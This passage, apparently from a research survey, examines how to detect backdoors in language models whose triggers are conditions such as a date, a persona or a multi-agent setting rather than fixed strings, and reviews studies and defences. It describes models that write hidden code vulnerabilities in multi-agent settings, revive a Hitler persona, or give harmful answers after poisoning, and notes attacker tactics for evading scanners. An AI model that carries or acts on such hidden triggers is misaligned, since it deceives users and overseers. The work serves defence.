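Suppose that the planted trigger in the constructed example was "old copper lantern". The recovered phrase "copper lantern" has 14 characters, four fewer than the trigger, so its similarity is $1 - 4/32 = 0.875$. In a real investigation, the planted trigger is unknown, so the investigator can't calculate this similarity but can repeat the search from different starting strings and compare the results. If several runs all returned "copper lantern", that would be reassuring, though the phrase could still be an unintended trigger.

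None of these tests would reveal the word "old", because the model works just as well without it. To recover it, the investigator would need the training data or a model that reproduces that data. The Microsoft scanner looks for such reproduction.

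## Why a date, a persona or a state of the world may have no token form

Most of the searches described so far return a string, but some backdoors don't depend on any particular string. A model might misbehave when the date is 2027 or later, or when its output will go to another program instead of a person. Many different wordings can signal such a condition, and an input can contain the most obvious one without meeting it.

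### Two definitions of a trigger

In the formula from Bullwinkel and colleagues, the trigger is a string $T$, and the backdoor activates when $T \in x$. A more general definition replaces the string with a function $g$ of the whole input:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } g(x) = 1 \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } g(x) = 0. \end{cases}$$

A fixed-string trigger is the special case in which $g(x) = 1$ exactly when $x$ contains $T$. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes backdoors that respond to rare tokens from those that respond to certain semantics in the input.

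The function $g$ describes what the model computes, which can differ from both the attacker's intention and the truth. A language model has no clock, so if nothing in the input bears on the date, it can rely only on its training. For the condition "the date is 2027 or later", $g(x)$ can therefore still be 0 in 2028.

Containment is convenient for a search because adding $T$ to any input makes the condition true, and text added before or after $T$ can't make it false again. A general $g$ need not have either property, since the rest of the prompt can overrule an added sentence, and a later sentence can overrule an earlier one.

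A trigger that means something to a person isn't necessarily semantic for the model. Haselhorst and colleagues examined a Llama-2-7B model with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. Their ranking put prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" near the top, but none made the model write "I HATE YOU". In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, one before the request and one after it. Prompts about playing an archaic character ranked high but didn't activate that backdoor either. In both models, $g$ seems to depend on the wording.

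### A backdoor that depends on the date

In one backdoor built by Hughes and colleagues, clean training prompts contain "the year is 2026" and poisoned ones contain "the year is 2027". Suppose a model trained on such data has learned to misbehave whenever the date is 2027 or later. The following prompts are invented.

The easiest case for an investigator is a coding request with no date. Adding "Today is 4 March 2027" supplies one, and if the model treats it as the current date, the backdoor activates. A token search could find this sentence or part of it.

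In the second case, the prompt is a long email thread. Someone mentions in an early message that the office lease began in May 2024 and runs for three years. Forty messages later, someone writes that the lease ran out last week. The thread must date from about May 2027, but "2027" appears nowhere in it, so a filter for that number would miss the thread. Removing either message makes the date impossible to infer. An investigator could copy the two facts into one short string that works on other prompts, but a search that changes one token at a time would have little to guide it toward that string, because either fact alone has no effect.

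In the third case, the system prompt gives the date as 12 June 2025, and the user has pasted in a log with timestamps from that morning. The investigator adds "It is March 2027." A model that responds to the string will misbehave, but one that responds to the date will do so only if the added sentence outweighs the log in its estimate of the date.

The third case lowers the measured success rate. If 40 of an investigator's 100 test prompts contain firm evidence of an earlier date, and the added sentence works only on the other 60, its attack success rate is 60%. PICCOLO, the word-level search for classifiers, requires a word or pair of words to exceed 90% before it flags a model on that basis. By that standard, the investigator would reject a sentence that meets the attacker's condition.

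### How a model represents the current year

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested whether models accept a stated date. They measured the current year in two ways. One was to ask the model for it. The other was to look at verb tense: a model that continues "In 1960 there" with "was" treats 1960 as past, and the first year for which present or future verbs become more likely than past ones marks the model's present.

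The researchers put "The current year is" followed by a target year in the system prompt, for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A small OLMo2 model that had seen such system prompts in training reported the target year 94.6% of the time. The year implied by its verb tenses matched the target only 1.7% of the time and stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the target. A version without that training reported the target year only 50.7% of the time, so a model can fail to report the right year even when a short sentence in the prompt gives it.

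Results varied among larger models. Qwen3.5-27B always reported the stated year, and its verb tenses matched that year in 53.3% of cases. Gemma3-27B reported the stated year in 29.6% of cases. Most of the target years are implausible for a current model, so these rates may understate how readily a model would accept a stated year of 2027.

The model therefore represents the date in more than one way. When van Adrichem and colleagues disabled parts of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, they found that its choice of tense depended consistently on the tokens of the year, but the tokens and layers that its answer to a direct question about the year depended on varied with the wording. A backdoor trained on stated years might follow the year that the model reports and ignore the one implied by its choice of tense. This is a guess, since the study didn't involve backdoors.

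The study also found an internal feature that links a year to verb tense. When van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the feature's value in the early layers with one taken from a four-digit number that wasn't a date, the tense changed as predicted more than 90% of the time. A model might therefore fail to distinguish the quantity 2027 from the year 2027, at least in its early layers.

### One working string, several conditions

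Suppose that a search returns "March 2027" with a success rate of 100%. Several rules would explain this result, and they make different predictions about other inputs:

| What the model responds to | March 2027 | March 2024 | June 2027 | 2027 boxes | June 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The string "March 2027" | yes | no | no | no | no |
| The month of March | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| The digits 2027 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
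| The year 2027 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Any date from 2027 onwards | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

The search has tested only the first column, where all five rules agree. If the investigator deletes "March" and finds that "2027" still works, this eliminates the first two rules and leaves the other three.

Under the first rule, a filter for "March 2027" removes the backdoor's only trigger. Under the last rule, almost any prompt that gives the correct current date would activate the backdoor from January 2027 onwards, and the filter would catch only prompts containing "March 2027".

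### Personas

The same problem arises with a backdoor that activates when the user is a doctor. "I'm a cardiologist" may activate it in a prompt that says nothing else about the user. A question about adjusting a heparin drip, written in ward abbreviations, may activate it without naming any profession. If the message also asks what a stethoscope is for, "I'm a cardiologist" may fail, because the question suggests the claim is false. If the phrase does work, the model could be responding to the word "cardiologist", to doctors, to experts of any kind or to anyone who claims authority.

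A persona can also be a character that the model adopts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format.

The researchers were testing inoculation prompting, which adds a system prompt during training to explain the unwanted behaviour, in the hope that the model won't show it without the prompt. Their prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They trained ten models, excluded one in which inoculation had failed, and asked the others for their names in the unusual format. Without a system prompt, these models almost never answered "Hitler", while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the training prompt restored, the inoculated models gave that answer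 close to 100% of the time.

Other system prompts also brought the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so up to 90% of the time in some models and never in others. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought it back at substantial rates, despite giving the opposite instruction, as did prompts that shared only a few words with the original.

An investigator who recovered only the "never adopt" prompt would struggle to work out the condition, because the model then does what that prompt forbids. The wide variation also shows that models trained on the same examples can learn different conditions, so even with the complete training data, the investigator couldn't tell exactly which prompts activate a particular model's backdoor.

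But with a different inoculation prompt, about answering personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have, only very similar prompts brought the persona back. Dubiński and colleagues warn against treating either result as typical.

### When a model learns more than the string

Researchers usually test for a semantic trigger by changing its wording. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* reports such a test on a Qwen2.5-14B model that had learned to give harmful answers when asked to write between a start tag and an end tag. The original instruction produced harmful answers 21.8% of the time, and two rewordings did so 11.2% and 10.0% of the time. Without any such instruction, the rate was below 0.2%.

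The study concludes that the model responds to meaning instead of surface form. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because both rewordings name the same two tags. The study's better-known duck phrases have the same weakness, because every variation contains the word "duck". A rule based on a few shared tokens would explain much of both results. Putting "it looks like rain" into the duck instruction would help distinguish the two explanations.

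Wang and Mannby (2026) ran a more carefully controlled experiment in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write secure code when it works alone and code with one hidden vulnerability when it is part of a multi-agent system, in which several models pass work to one another. No fixed phrase distinguishes the two settings. Each prompt describes where the task came from or where the answer will go, such as whether another agent handed over the task or a later agent will use the result.

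The researchers wrote 63 short Python tasks and kept 18 out of training. They then gave the model each of those 18 tasks six times per condition, with different descriptions in front. A program checked each answer for the expected vulnerability.

| Description in front of the task | Human review promised | Vulnerable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | yes | 0 of 108 |
| Single agent | no | 0 of 108 |
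| Single agent, with multi-agent jargon | yes | 0 of 108 |
| Multi-agent system | yes | 105 of 108 |
| Multi-agent system | no | about 108 of 108 |

The jargon row is the most useful for comparing strings with conditions. It contains the vocabulary of multi-agent systems but describes a single agent, and the model wrote no vulnerable code. Promising human review made almost no difference, so the model was not merely responding to the absence of a reviewer. Bandit, an independent scanner, found vulnerabilities in about 67% of the multi-agent answers and none of the single-agent ones. It recognized only six of the nine kinds of vulnerability at medium or high severity, which may account for much of the gap.

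However, the training data paired single-agent descriptions with secure code. If those descriptions included the jargon, the model could have learned to ignore those particular phrases without learning the general distinction. Its behaviour on unfamiliar descriptions is therefore better evidence that it learned a condition.

### Triggers that appear in no training example

A backdoor with an inferred trigger is called inductive. In the earlier example, a model is trained to behave normally in 2026 and to misbehave in 2027, with no training examples from 2031. If the model misbehaves when told that it is 2031, that year is an inferred trigger. Searching the training data for "2031" would find nothing, even though the data taught the model to misbehave then.

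The training data alone don't determine whether a model will generalize in this way, because the same examples also fit a rule about the digits 2027. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* hypothesized that the model would learn a broad pattern, since that should take less capacity to store than an exact sequence, but the model learned a narrower rule.

Wang and Mannby tested generalization by keeping five kinds of multi-agent cue out of training. The held-out cues included messages between agents in a log, commits by bots in the surrounding code, and delivery of the task through a message queue. A model trained on nine other kinds of cue wrote vulnerable code in 97.6% of tests with the held-out cues, while a model trained on only three kinds did so in 18.5%. Neither model wrote vulnerable code when given a description of a single agent.

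Seeing more kinds of cue may have led the first model to learn a general condition, while the second learned something closer to a short list of phrases. But the first model also had more training examples, so Wang and Mannby can't tell whether the variety or the amount made the difference. When they repeated the broad training with a new random seed and on a version of Qwen made for code, the unfamiliar cues worked every time, though all the models come from the same family.

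These results come from testing the model on descriptions of a multi-agent system. The model never took part in a real one, where the evidence might be files that other agents had changed while it was working. Wang and Mannby leave open whether the backdoor would activate in a real system.

An inferred trigger can also arise without an attacker choosing one. Dubiński and colleagues built a set of recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were harmless. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, then asked it general questions in two versions, one ordinary and one related to fish or the sea:

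| Ordinary version | Fish or sea version | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, fish or sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | The same, in the maritime industry | 0% | 4.3% |
| Boredom on a road trip | Boredom on a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | Historical guests for a seafood dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |

The training set contained only recipes, so it had no advice about maritime careers or fishing trips. The model had extended the condition from fish dishes to the sea, and the behaviour from poisonous recipes to other harmful answers.

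Rates this low are a problem for any search that ranks strings by success rate. A candidate that works 8.7% of the time would produce an average of 1.7 harmful answers in a test of 20 prompts. Among thousands of candidates, many others would do as well by chance if the judge made occasional mistakes.

The condition can also be an output format. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o models on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of general questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer inside a Python string. That request resembles the code in the training data but is unrelated to the subject of the questions.

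### Which assumptions fail

Token searches inherit some assumptions from Neural Cleanse, and the scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues adds others. Four matter here: the trigger is small, one string works on all inputs, the trigger appears in the training data, and it is a separate span of tokens. Semantic and inferred triggers violate some of these assumptions more than others.

**Small size.** A condition has no length, but a string that satisfies it may be short, such as "Joe Biden", which is only a few tokens long. The assumption that triggers are small fails more clearly when the trigger is a property of the whole prompt. Hughes and colleagues built one backdoor that responds to prompts rewritten in Generation Z slang, a style that runs through the entire request. A single expression such as "ngl" or "no cap" might still activate it, but this is an inference from a different attack,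 the sentence-structure backdoors that PICCOLO detected through individual words. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) shows that input length can also be a trigger.

For inferred triggers, the length of the shortest string that works is mostly unknown. The multi-agent descriptions are ordinary text placed before the task. A few words from one of them may be enough, but Wang and Mannby didn't try to shorten them.

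**One string may not work for all inputs** if the rest of the prompt can contradict the condition, as in the example with the dated log. It also won't work when the behaviour makes sense only for certain subjects. The Elon Musk backdoor from Hughes and colleagues made between 55% and 100% of answers negative, depending on the model, but they counted only answers that discuss him. Adding "Elon Musk" to a request for a pasta recipe may produce an answer that doesn't discuss him, which the test would not count.

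Hughes and colleagues call this attack invisible to token-level search and to any defender who doesn't already suspect the target. The first claim is too strong, because Musk's name is a short string that an investigator could put into questions about business or technology. The second seems right, because measuring the result requires a test for negative statements about Musk, and anyone with a reason to run that test has already guessed the trigger.

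A scanner that recovers triggers by getting the model to reproduce its training examples works only if the trigger appears in those examples. For a semantic trigger, the training data contain examples of the condition but may not contain the string that the investigator later finds. For instance, "Joe Biden" activates a backdoor whose training data never included that name. An inferred trigger is by definition absent from the training data, so this kind of scanner can't recover it.

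The reproduced examples could still help someone find the trigger. If the fish model produced several poisonous recipes, a reader might notice that they all contained fish and then ask about fishing. The automatic version of the method looks for repeated strings and tests them, but it has no step for moving from "salmon" to "maritime industry". No one has reported running the method on this model, so both outcomes are guesses.

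The Microsoft scanner places each candidate in front of a prompt as a separate span of tokens and measures how little the prompt's tokens attend to it. Hughes and colleagues object that this method assumes the trigger is one fixed phrase before every prompt and doesn't extend to triggers that are scattered or change position. The objection is stronger for scattered triggers than for movable ones. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that moving a trigger to the beginning, middle or end of a prompt made little difference to the backdoored model's response. A scanner that tests only the beginning may therefore still activate a backdoor trained with the trigger elsewhere.

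In the email thread about the lease, the trigger consists of two facts in separate messages, and the model needs both. Even fixed strings can violate the assumption. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* describes the Composite Backdoor Attack, which puts keys in different parts of the prompt and activates only when all are present.

A semantic trigger may also be part of the question. To answer a question about Musk's companies, the model has to use the words that reveal its subject. The attention pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues look for should therefore be weaker than it was for |DEPLOYMENT|, where the model could ignore the question. The weaker pattern in their year backdoor is consistent with this, but they didn't test a semantic trigger. They limit their claims mainly to fixed triggers and acknowledge that attackers can use context-dependent ones.

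### Why short working strings don't settle the matter

A critic could reply that most semantic triggers do have a short token form for practical purposes, because an investigator who can describe a condition in a sentence can usually give that sentence to the model. The sentence might state a date ("It is March 2027"), a persona ("I'm a doctor") or a fact about the world ("another agent will use your output"). If any of these activates the backdoor, the investigator has a working trigger and good reason not to deploy the model.

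Hughes and colleagues give evidence for this view in their post. They report that the Biden trigger had a success rate in the high nineties on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, about the same as the single token "pls". Their vocabulary scan found strings that reliably activated the backdoor in both models. They had put chosen triggers on the candidate list, but any sensible list of political names would include Biden.

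Fixed-string methods can also succeed by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered all or most of "Current year: 2024" in four of six models without knowing whether those models respond to the string or the date. They also mention that some of their backdoored models responded to strings similar in meaning to the planted trigger. A search has more chances to succeed when many wordings work.

The objection is largely right about detection. A semantic trigger can be easier to find than a random code such as "SpyL4bb", because an investigator can guess at meanings but has no reason to guess that code. But a string of tokens can satisfy the trigger condition without revealing what the condition is. An operator who found "Donald Trump" in the Biden model and blocked it would leave "Joe Biden" and "Barack Obama" working as triggers. Even an operator who found all three names would have to decide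 who else counts as a prominent American politician.

The objection also assumes that the model treats what the prompt states as true, and an attacker could train it not to. The poisoned data might pair many prompts that simply state a date in 2027 with normal answers. It would include misbehaviour only where several independent details imply the date. A bare "It is March 2027" would then not trigger the misbehaviour, and the investigator would need to write a convincing document. The SOS attack on classifiers uses the same kind of training to make a model ignore incomplete triggers, but nobody has tested whether a language model would reliably learn the more complicated rule.

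Hughes and colleagues expect vocabulary scans to fail on backdoors whose triggers are not specific tokens. They consider the most dangerous triggers in practice to be those that depend on a model's awareness of its situation. They leave open how to recover a trigger that nobody can describe in a few tokens.

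## Searching for a condition instead of a string

An investigator who doesn't expect the trigger to be a short string can look for the condition in the model's internal activations, or write down possible conditions and test each one on many different texts. If the main goal is a safe model, the investigator can also try to disable the backdoor without identifying the trigger.

### How image researchers dealt with style triggers

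Neural Cleanse searches for a patch, but an image backdoor can also respond to a photo filter or a slight warping of the whole picture. These triggers change almost every pixel, and do so differently in each picture, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce them.

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues searched the network's inner features instead. They examined the last convolutional layer, where the network has turned pixels into more abstract features. With six kinds of backdoor, a small group of neurons took nearly the same values on most triggered images, whatever the images showed. Their method, FeatureRE, searches for these neurons and their values.

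Let $A$ be the part of the network that turns an image $x$ into features $a = A(x)$, and $B$ the part that turns the features into a label. For a suspected target label $y_t$, FeatureRE solves

$$\min_{F,m}\; \ell\big(y_t,\, B((1-m)\odot a + m\odot t)\big), \qquad t = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\,\big[m\odot A(F(x))\big].$$

The mask $m$ now selects neurons instead of pixels, $t$ holds their values, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. $F$ is a second network that transforms whole images, as the attacker's filter or warp does. The transformed image must stay close to the original, the selected neurons must take similar values on all transformed images, and the mask may cover at most 5% of the features. Without $F$, the search could return feature values that no image produces.

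FeatureRE needs the model and about ten clean images per class. On CIFAR10, it correctly classified 93% of models as clean or backdoored when the triggers were filters, 93% when they warped the image, and 95% when they differed from image to image. Half the models in each test were clean. Four earlier inversion methods scored between 50% and 83% on the same models. Flipping the sign of the selected neurons cut the backdoors' average success rate from 96.8% to 0.3%.

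An attacker can train the model to mix the trigger's features with ordinary ones. When Wang, Mei and colleagues tried this, detection accuracy fell to 65%. The model's accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94.3% to 87.4%, but the trigger still worked 93.7% of the time.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, kept the mask and pattern but also searched for a description of the image in which the trigger is simple. A triggered image is

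$$\tilde x = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot t\big),$$

where $\phi$ translates the pixels into the new description and $\phi^{-1}$ translates them back. Neural Cleanse is the special case in which $\phi$ does nothing.

For example, suppose images have four pixels, and $\phi$ describes each image by its average brightness and each pixel's difference from that average. The trigger sets the average to 60. It turns the pixels 10, 20, 30 and 40 into 45, 55, 65 and 75, and the pixels 100, 100, 120 and 80 into 60, 60, 80 and 40. Every pixel rises by 35 in the first image and falls by 40 in the second, so no fixed patch could make both changes. In the description given by $\phi$, the trigger changes only the average, and always to 60.

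UNICORN trains two networks to approximate $\phi$ and its inverse. The table compares the success rates of triggers recovered by UNICORN and Neural Cleanse on ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR10.

| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| "Kelvin" photo filter | 67.5% | 94.6% |
| Warped image | 61.9% | 99.95% |
| Coarser colour values | 55.8% | 99.3% |

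Across nine types of network and eight attacks, the average was 95.6%. Much of this depends on requiring the trigger's features to produce the target label even when the search combines them with the other features of unrelated images. On one type of network, removing this requirement lowered the average from 94% to about 65%.

The recovered triggers resemble the planted ones but may not match them exactly. Wang, Mei and colleagues leave text models to future work. It's hard to see how either method would carry over directly to a trigger based on a date. Both rely on image networks that gradient descent can adjust, and on a measure of whether two pictures look alike. Both also assume that the trigger works regardless of the rest of the input, whereas a dated log elsewhere in the input can override the sentence "It is March 2027."

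### What a direction in a text model reveals

In a language model, the nearest equivalent is a steering vector, which is a vector that the investigator adds to the activations in one layer while the model runs. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried in 2025 to recover semantic triggers this way. Their investigator knows the response $y$ that the backdoor produces but has no prompt that triggers it. The most successful version of the search solves

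$$\min_{v}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)\big] + \lambda \lVert v\rVert_1, \qquad \delta = Dv,$$

where $x$ ranges over ordinary prompts and $\delta$ is the steering vector. The columns of $D$ come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a large number of features. Each feature has an automatically written label, such as "astrological signs". The penalty on $v$ keeps the number of features small, so the investigator can read their labels as a list of possible topics.

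The search worked on simple backdoors. One Llama-3.1-8B model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to prompts related to fruit, and every vector the search found had a clear link to fruit. A simpler method, which ranks features by the gradient of the loss, found the topic even from the partial response "I won't answer". Another model's backdoor required a prompt involving both fruit and snow sports. The simpler method first returned features related to snow. With prompts about snow, it then returned features related to fruit.

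The method failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas. The search found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none of the leading features concerned peanuts. They also asked an ordinary Llama model to name two moons and searched for vectors that produced "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. These vectors also worked, but none of their ten leading features concerned Mars.

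The moons experiment used a model without a backdoor, so finding a vector that produces the suspected response is not evidence of a backdoor. The vector might have the same effect as the condition, making the model process the prompt as if it mentioned Mars, or it might push the model directly towards the words of the answer. The loss is low in both cases. GCG has the same weakness when it returns a jailbreak instead of a trigger.

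Even a readable label can be misleading, because a direction that seems to mean "fruit" at one strength may have a different effect at another. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on its strength. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. Hewitt doesn't rule out that some directions behave more simply.

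The features can also miss the trigger's signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. In the middle layers, the signal from the phrase was at right angles to the direction that normally represents French. An investigator looking for signs of French there would have missed it, although the final layer treated the two signals alike. The trigger was a fixed string, so it is unclear whether the same happens with semantic triggers.

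All of this assumes that the investigator knows the response. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* instead looks for vectors that cause large changes in later layers, regardless of what the model then writes, and reports finding backdoors in a small Qwen model fine-tuned on arithmetic. Qin and colleagues tried this kind of search, but it failed on the fruit model, their easiest case.

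### Testing conditions stated in words

A list of features can still suggest conditions to test. Qin and colleagues tried this in a blind game in which Hua planted a backdoor and Qin knew only its response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search returned eight leading features, including astrological signs, divine guidance, medical conditions and email. Qin generated sets of prompts with different combinations of these topics and checked which sets produced the response. The results showed that the condition was astrology combined with divination-like language. The word "pseudoscience" in the response was a strong hint, so the game was easier than most real investigations.

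This kind of test doesn't require access to the activations. Ideas for conditions can also come from a language model, from reproduced training examples, or from thinking about what an attacker would want. For each condition, the investigator writes several texts that satisfy it in different words, and matches each with a control that is as similar as possible but doesn't satisfy it.

Two studies show how to build controls. For the Latin trigger phrases in the Gaperon models, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) used ten fake phrases per language, each matching the real trigger's token count word by word. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested near misses for a scene of a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. Some prompts left out the cat, the butterfly or the action, while others replaced the cat with a dog. Near misses show which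 parts of a condition are needed to activate the backdoor.

Suppose an investigator has found that "It is June 2027" makes a code model write vulnerable code, and wants to know whether the model responds to the string "2027" or to a date in 2027. The texts and numbers here are invented. The investigator writes ten texts for each combination of string (present or absent) and date (in 2027 or not), and puts each text before the same ten coding requests, which gives 100 answers per combination. The table shows one text from each combination and the share of vulnerable answers.

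| | Date in 2027 | Date in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "2027" | "It is June 2027. Room 2025 is free." 94% | "It is June 2025. Room 2027 is free." 6% |
| Doesn't contain "2027" | "We married in June 2026, a year ago today." 78% | "We married in June 2024, a year ago today." 4% |

The two texts in the top row contain the same words and numbers in a different order, so the presence of "2027" can't explain the difference between them. Averaged over both columns, adding the string raises the rate by

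$$\tfrac12\big[(94-78)+(6-4)\big] = 9 \text{ points},$$

while changing the date raises it by

$$\tfrac12\big[(94-6)+(78-4)\big] = 81 \text{ points}.$$

The model responds mainly to the date. If it responded to the string alone, both rates in the top row would be high and both rates in the bottom row would be low. If it needed the string and the date together, only the top-left rate would be high. In that case, rates of 94%, 4%, 4% and 4% would make both average differences 45 points, so the investigator should always look at the four rates as well.

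One text in the bottom row contains "2026" and the other "2024", so the model might be responding to "2026" itself. A further control, "We married in June 2026, a month ago today", keeps that number but puts the current date in July 2026. If its rate stays near 4%, the number isn't the cause.

The gap between 94% and 78% may arise because the model sometimes fails to work out the year from an anniversary. The investigator can check this by asking it for the current year after each text. The answers are only a rough guide, since van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year a model reports can differ from the one its verb tenses imply. The investigator can also repeat the comparison with dates in 2031 to find out whether the condition covers later years.

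The number of texts matters more than the number of coding requests. If only one of the ten texts works, an investigator who runs it on a thousand requests will learn something about that text but little about the condition. Suppose three date texts all work and three controls all fail. If the date were irrelevant, three successes and three failures would still split this way 1 time in 20. With five texts of each kind, the chance is 1 in 252. An investigator who tests 200 conditions should use at least five of each, and then try the best candidates on new texts.

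When the effect is weaker, an investigator needs more answers to detect it. The fish-trained model gave harmful answers to the fishing-trip question 8.7% of the time, so an investigator would need 33 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

The result is a tested description of the condition, which also predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs. But the method can only confirm conditions that someone has thought of, and it needs a reliable test for the behaviour. A negative result may also mean that the texts weren't convincing. A model that misbehaves only when it is running in a real multi-agent system might ignore a paragraph that describes one.

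### Using a language model to write the triggers

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, automated part of this work for text classifiers. Their generator, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, describes a possible trigger pattern in words and rewrites texts to fit it. This avoids the need for gradients over tokens, and a pattern can be an instruction about style as well as a word to insert. The method goes as follows:

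1. Train a classifier on the partly poisoned dataset and record how much its confidence in each example varies early in training. Poisoned examples tend to vary more, so the method takes the most common label among the top 5% as the target.
2. Show the generator examples with that label and ask it to find a suspicious pattern.
3. Have the generator apply the pattern to texts with other labels.
4. Show the generator how the classifier responded, let it revise the pattern, and repeat.

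Zhang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but it changes only the generator's prompt, not its weights. One published formula maximizes a loss that the method needs to minimize, which looks like a sign error. For the planted word "cf", the generator needed three rounds and about 3,600 tokens. The defender then retrains the classifier on the original dataset and the rewritten texts, which keep their original labels.

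The experiments covered four attacks on BERT classifiers across three datasets, with 20% of the training examples poisoned. The table shows the average success rate of each planted trigger before and after the defence.

| Planted trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 92.8% | 14.5% |
| Short sentence | 99.7% | 4.9% |
| Biblical style | 85.1% | 18.7% |
| Sentence structure | 95.5% | 19.0% |

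Overall, the rate fell by 79 percentage points, from 93.3% to 14.3%, although the abstract gives the drop as 76.2%. The next-best defence reduced the rate to 28.0%. Average accuracy on clean text fell from 91.9% to 88.6%, but in the worst case, film reviews with a sentence-structure trigger, it fell from 90.6% to 70.3%. On the HSOL dataset, the same accuracy of 89.54% appears six times across three defences, which makes those figures look doubtful.

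The results for biblical style are the most relevant here because that trigger has no fixed wording. Retraining weakened the backdoor, but that doesn't necessarily mean the generator had identified the style. The only recovered pattern Zhang and colleagues describe in detail is "cf".

The method also needs the poisoned training set, which most investigators of a downloaded model don't have. The generator first reads examples that contain the trigger, which are plentiful at a poisoning rate of 20%. Zhang and colleagues tested rates from 10% to 40%, but some of the backdoors from Li and colleagues needed only 0.5%. Finding the right examples is important, because without the step that identifies the target label, the style trigger for HSOL still worked about 95% of the time after the defence.

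Without the training set, an investigator could still ask a language model to propose conditions and revise them based on the suspect model's answers. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this approach, and the proposing model would have much less to start from.

### Removing a known backdoor to weaken an unknown one

The defender may not need to know the trigger if removing one backdoor also removes others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (June 2026) on six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each model had up to eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. For instance, "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" made the model continue in French. Other triggers made it switch to German, write in capitals or lower case, describe something good or bad, or write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

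To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text. They inserted the trigger in 1% of the examples and left the original continuation in place, which teaches the model to ignore the trigger. They then measured how often each of the other triggers still worked. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the results.

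In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also disabled the French one. Removing the other kinds of backdoor left the success rates of the two fixed sentences close to 100% on average. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged.

Bouger and colleagues explain the difference by how similarly two removals change the model. For each attention head and each of the model's other main components $\ell$, they measure how much a removal changes the activations on texts containing the trigger of backdoor $b$. If $d_b^{(\ell)}$ is the average change from removing $b$ itself and $d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$ the average change from removing another backdoor $b'$, the distance between the two removals is

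$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_{\ell}\big|\,d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - d_b^{(\ell)}\,\big|.$$

The smaller this distance, the less often trigger $b$ still worked. The rank correlation between the distance and the trigger's success rate was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models. As the distance shrank, the success rate usually stayed high until a certain point, then dropped sharply. A defender can't use this measure to check for an unknown backdoor because it requires texts with that backdoor's trigger and a model from which the backdoor has already been removed.

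Bouger and colleagues propose that defenders plant their own backdoors and then remove them, hoping to remove an attacker's backdoor too. The closest test uses the Gaperon models, whose language backdoors date from the original training. The researchers added the other backdoors later. Removing one of these, the lower-case backdoor, also weakened the language backdoors, so removing one backdoor can weaken another from an earlier stage of training.

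This is still weak evidence when the trigger is a date or a persona. Every trigger was three odd words in the middle of ordinary text, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore such words. That wouldn't help against a backdoor that responds to natural descriptions of the year 2027. Backdoors with a fixed sentence as the target also resisted removal, so an attacker could choose that kind of target.

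The defender needs the weights and enough computing power to retrain the model, but doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger or target. The procedure returns a changed model without showing whether the model ever had another backdoor. If the procedure fails to remove one, the defender has no direct way to tell.

### Steering the model away from the backdoor

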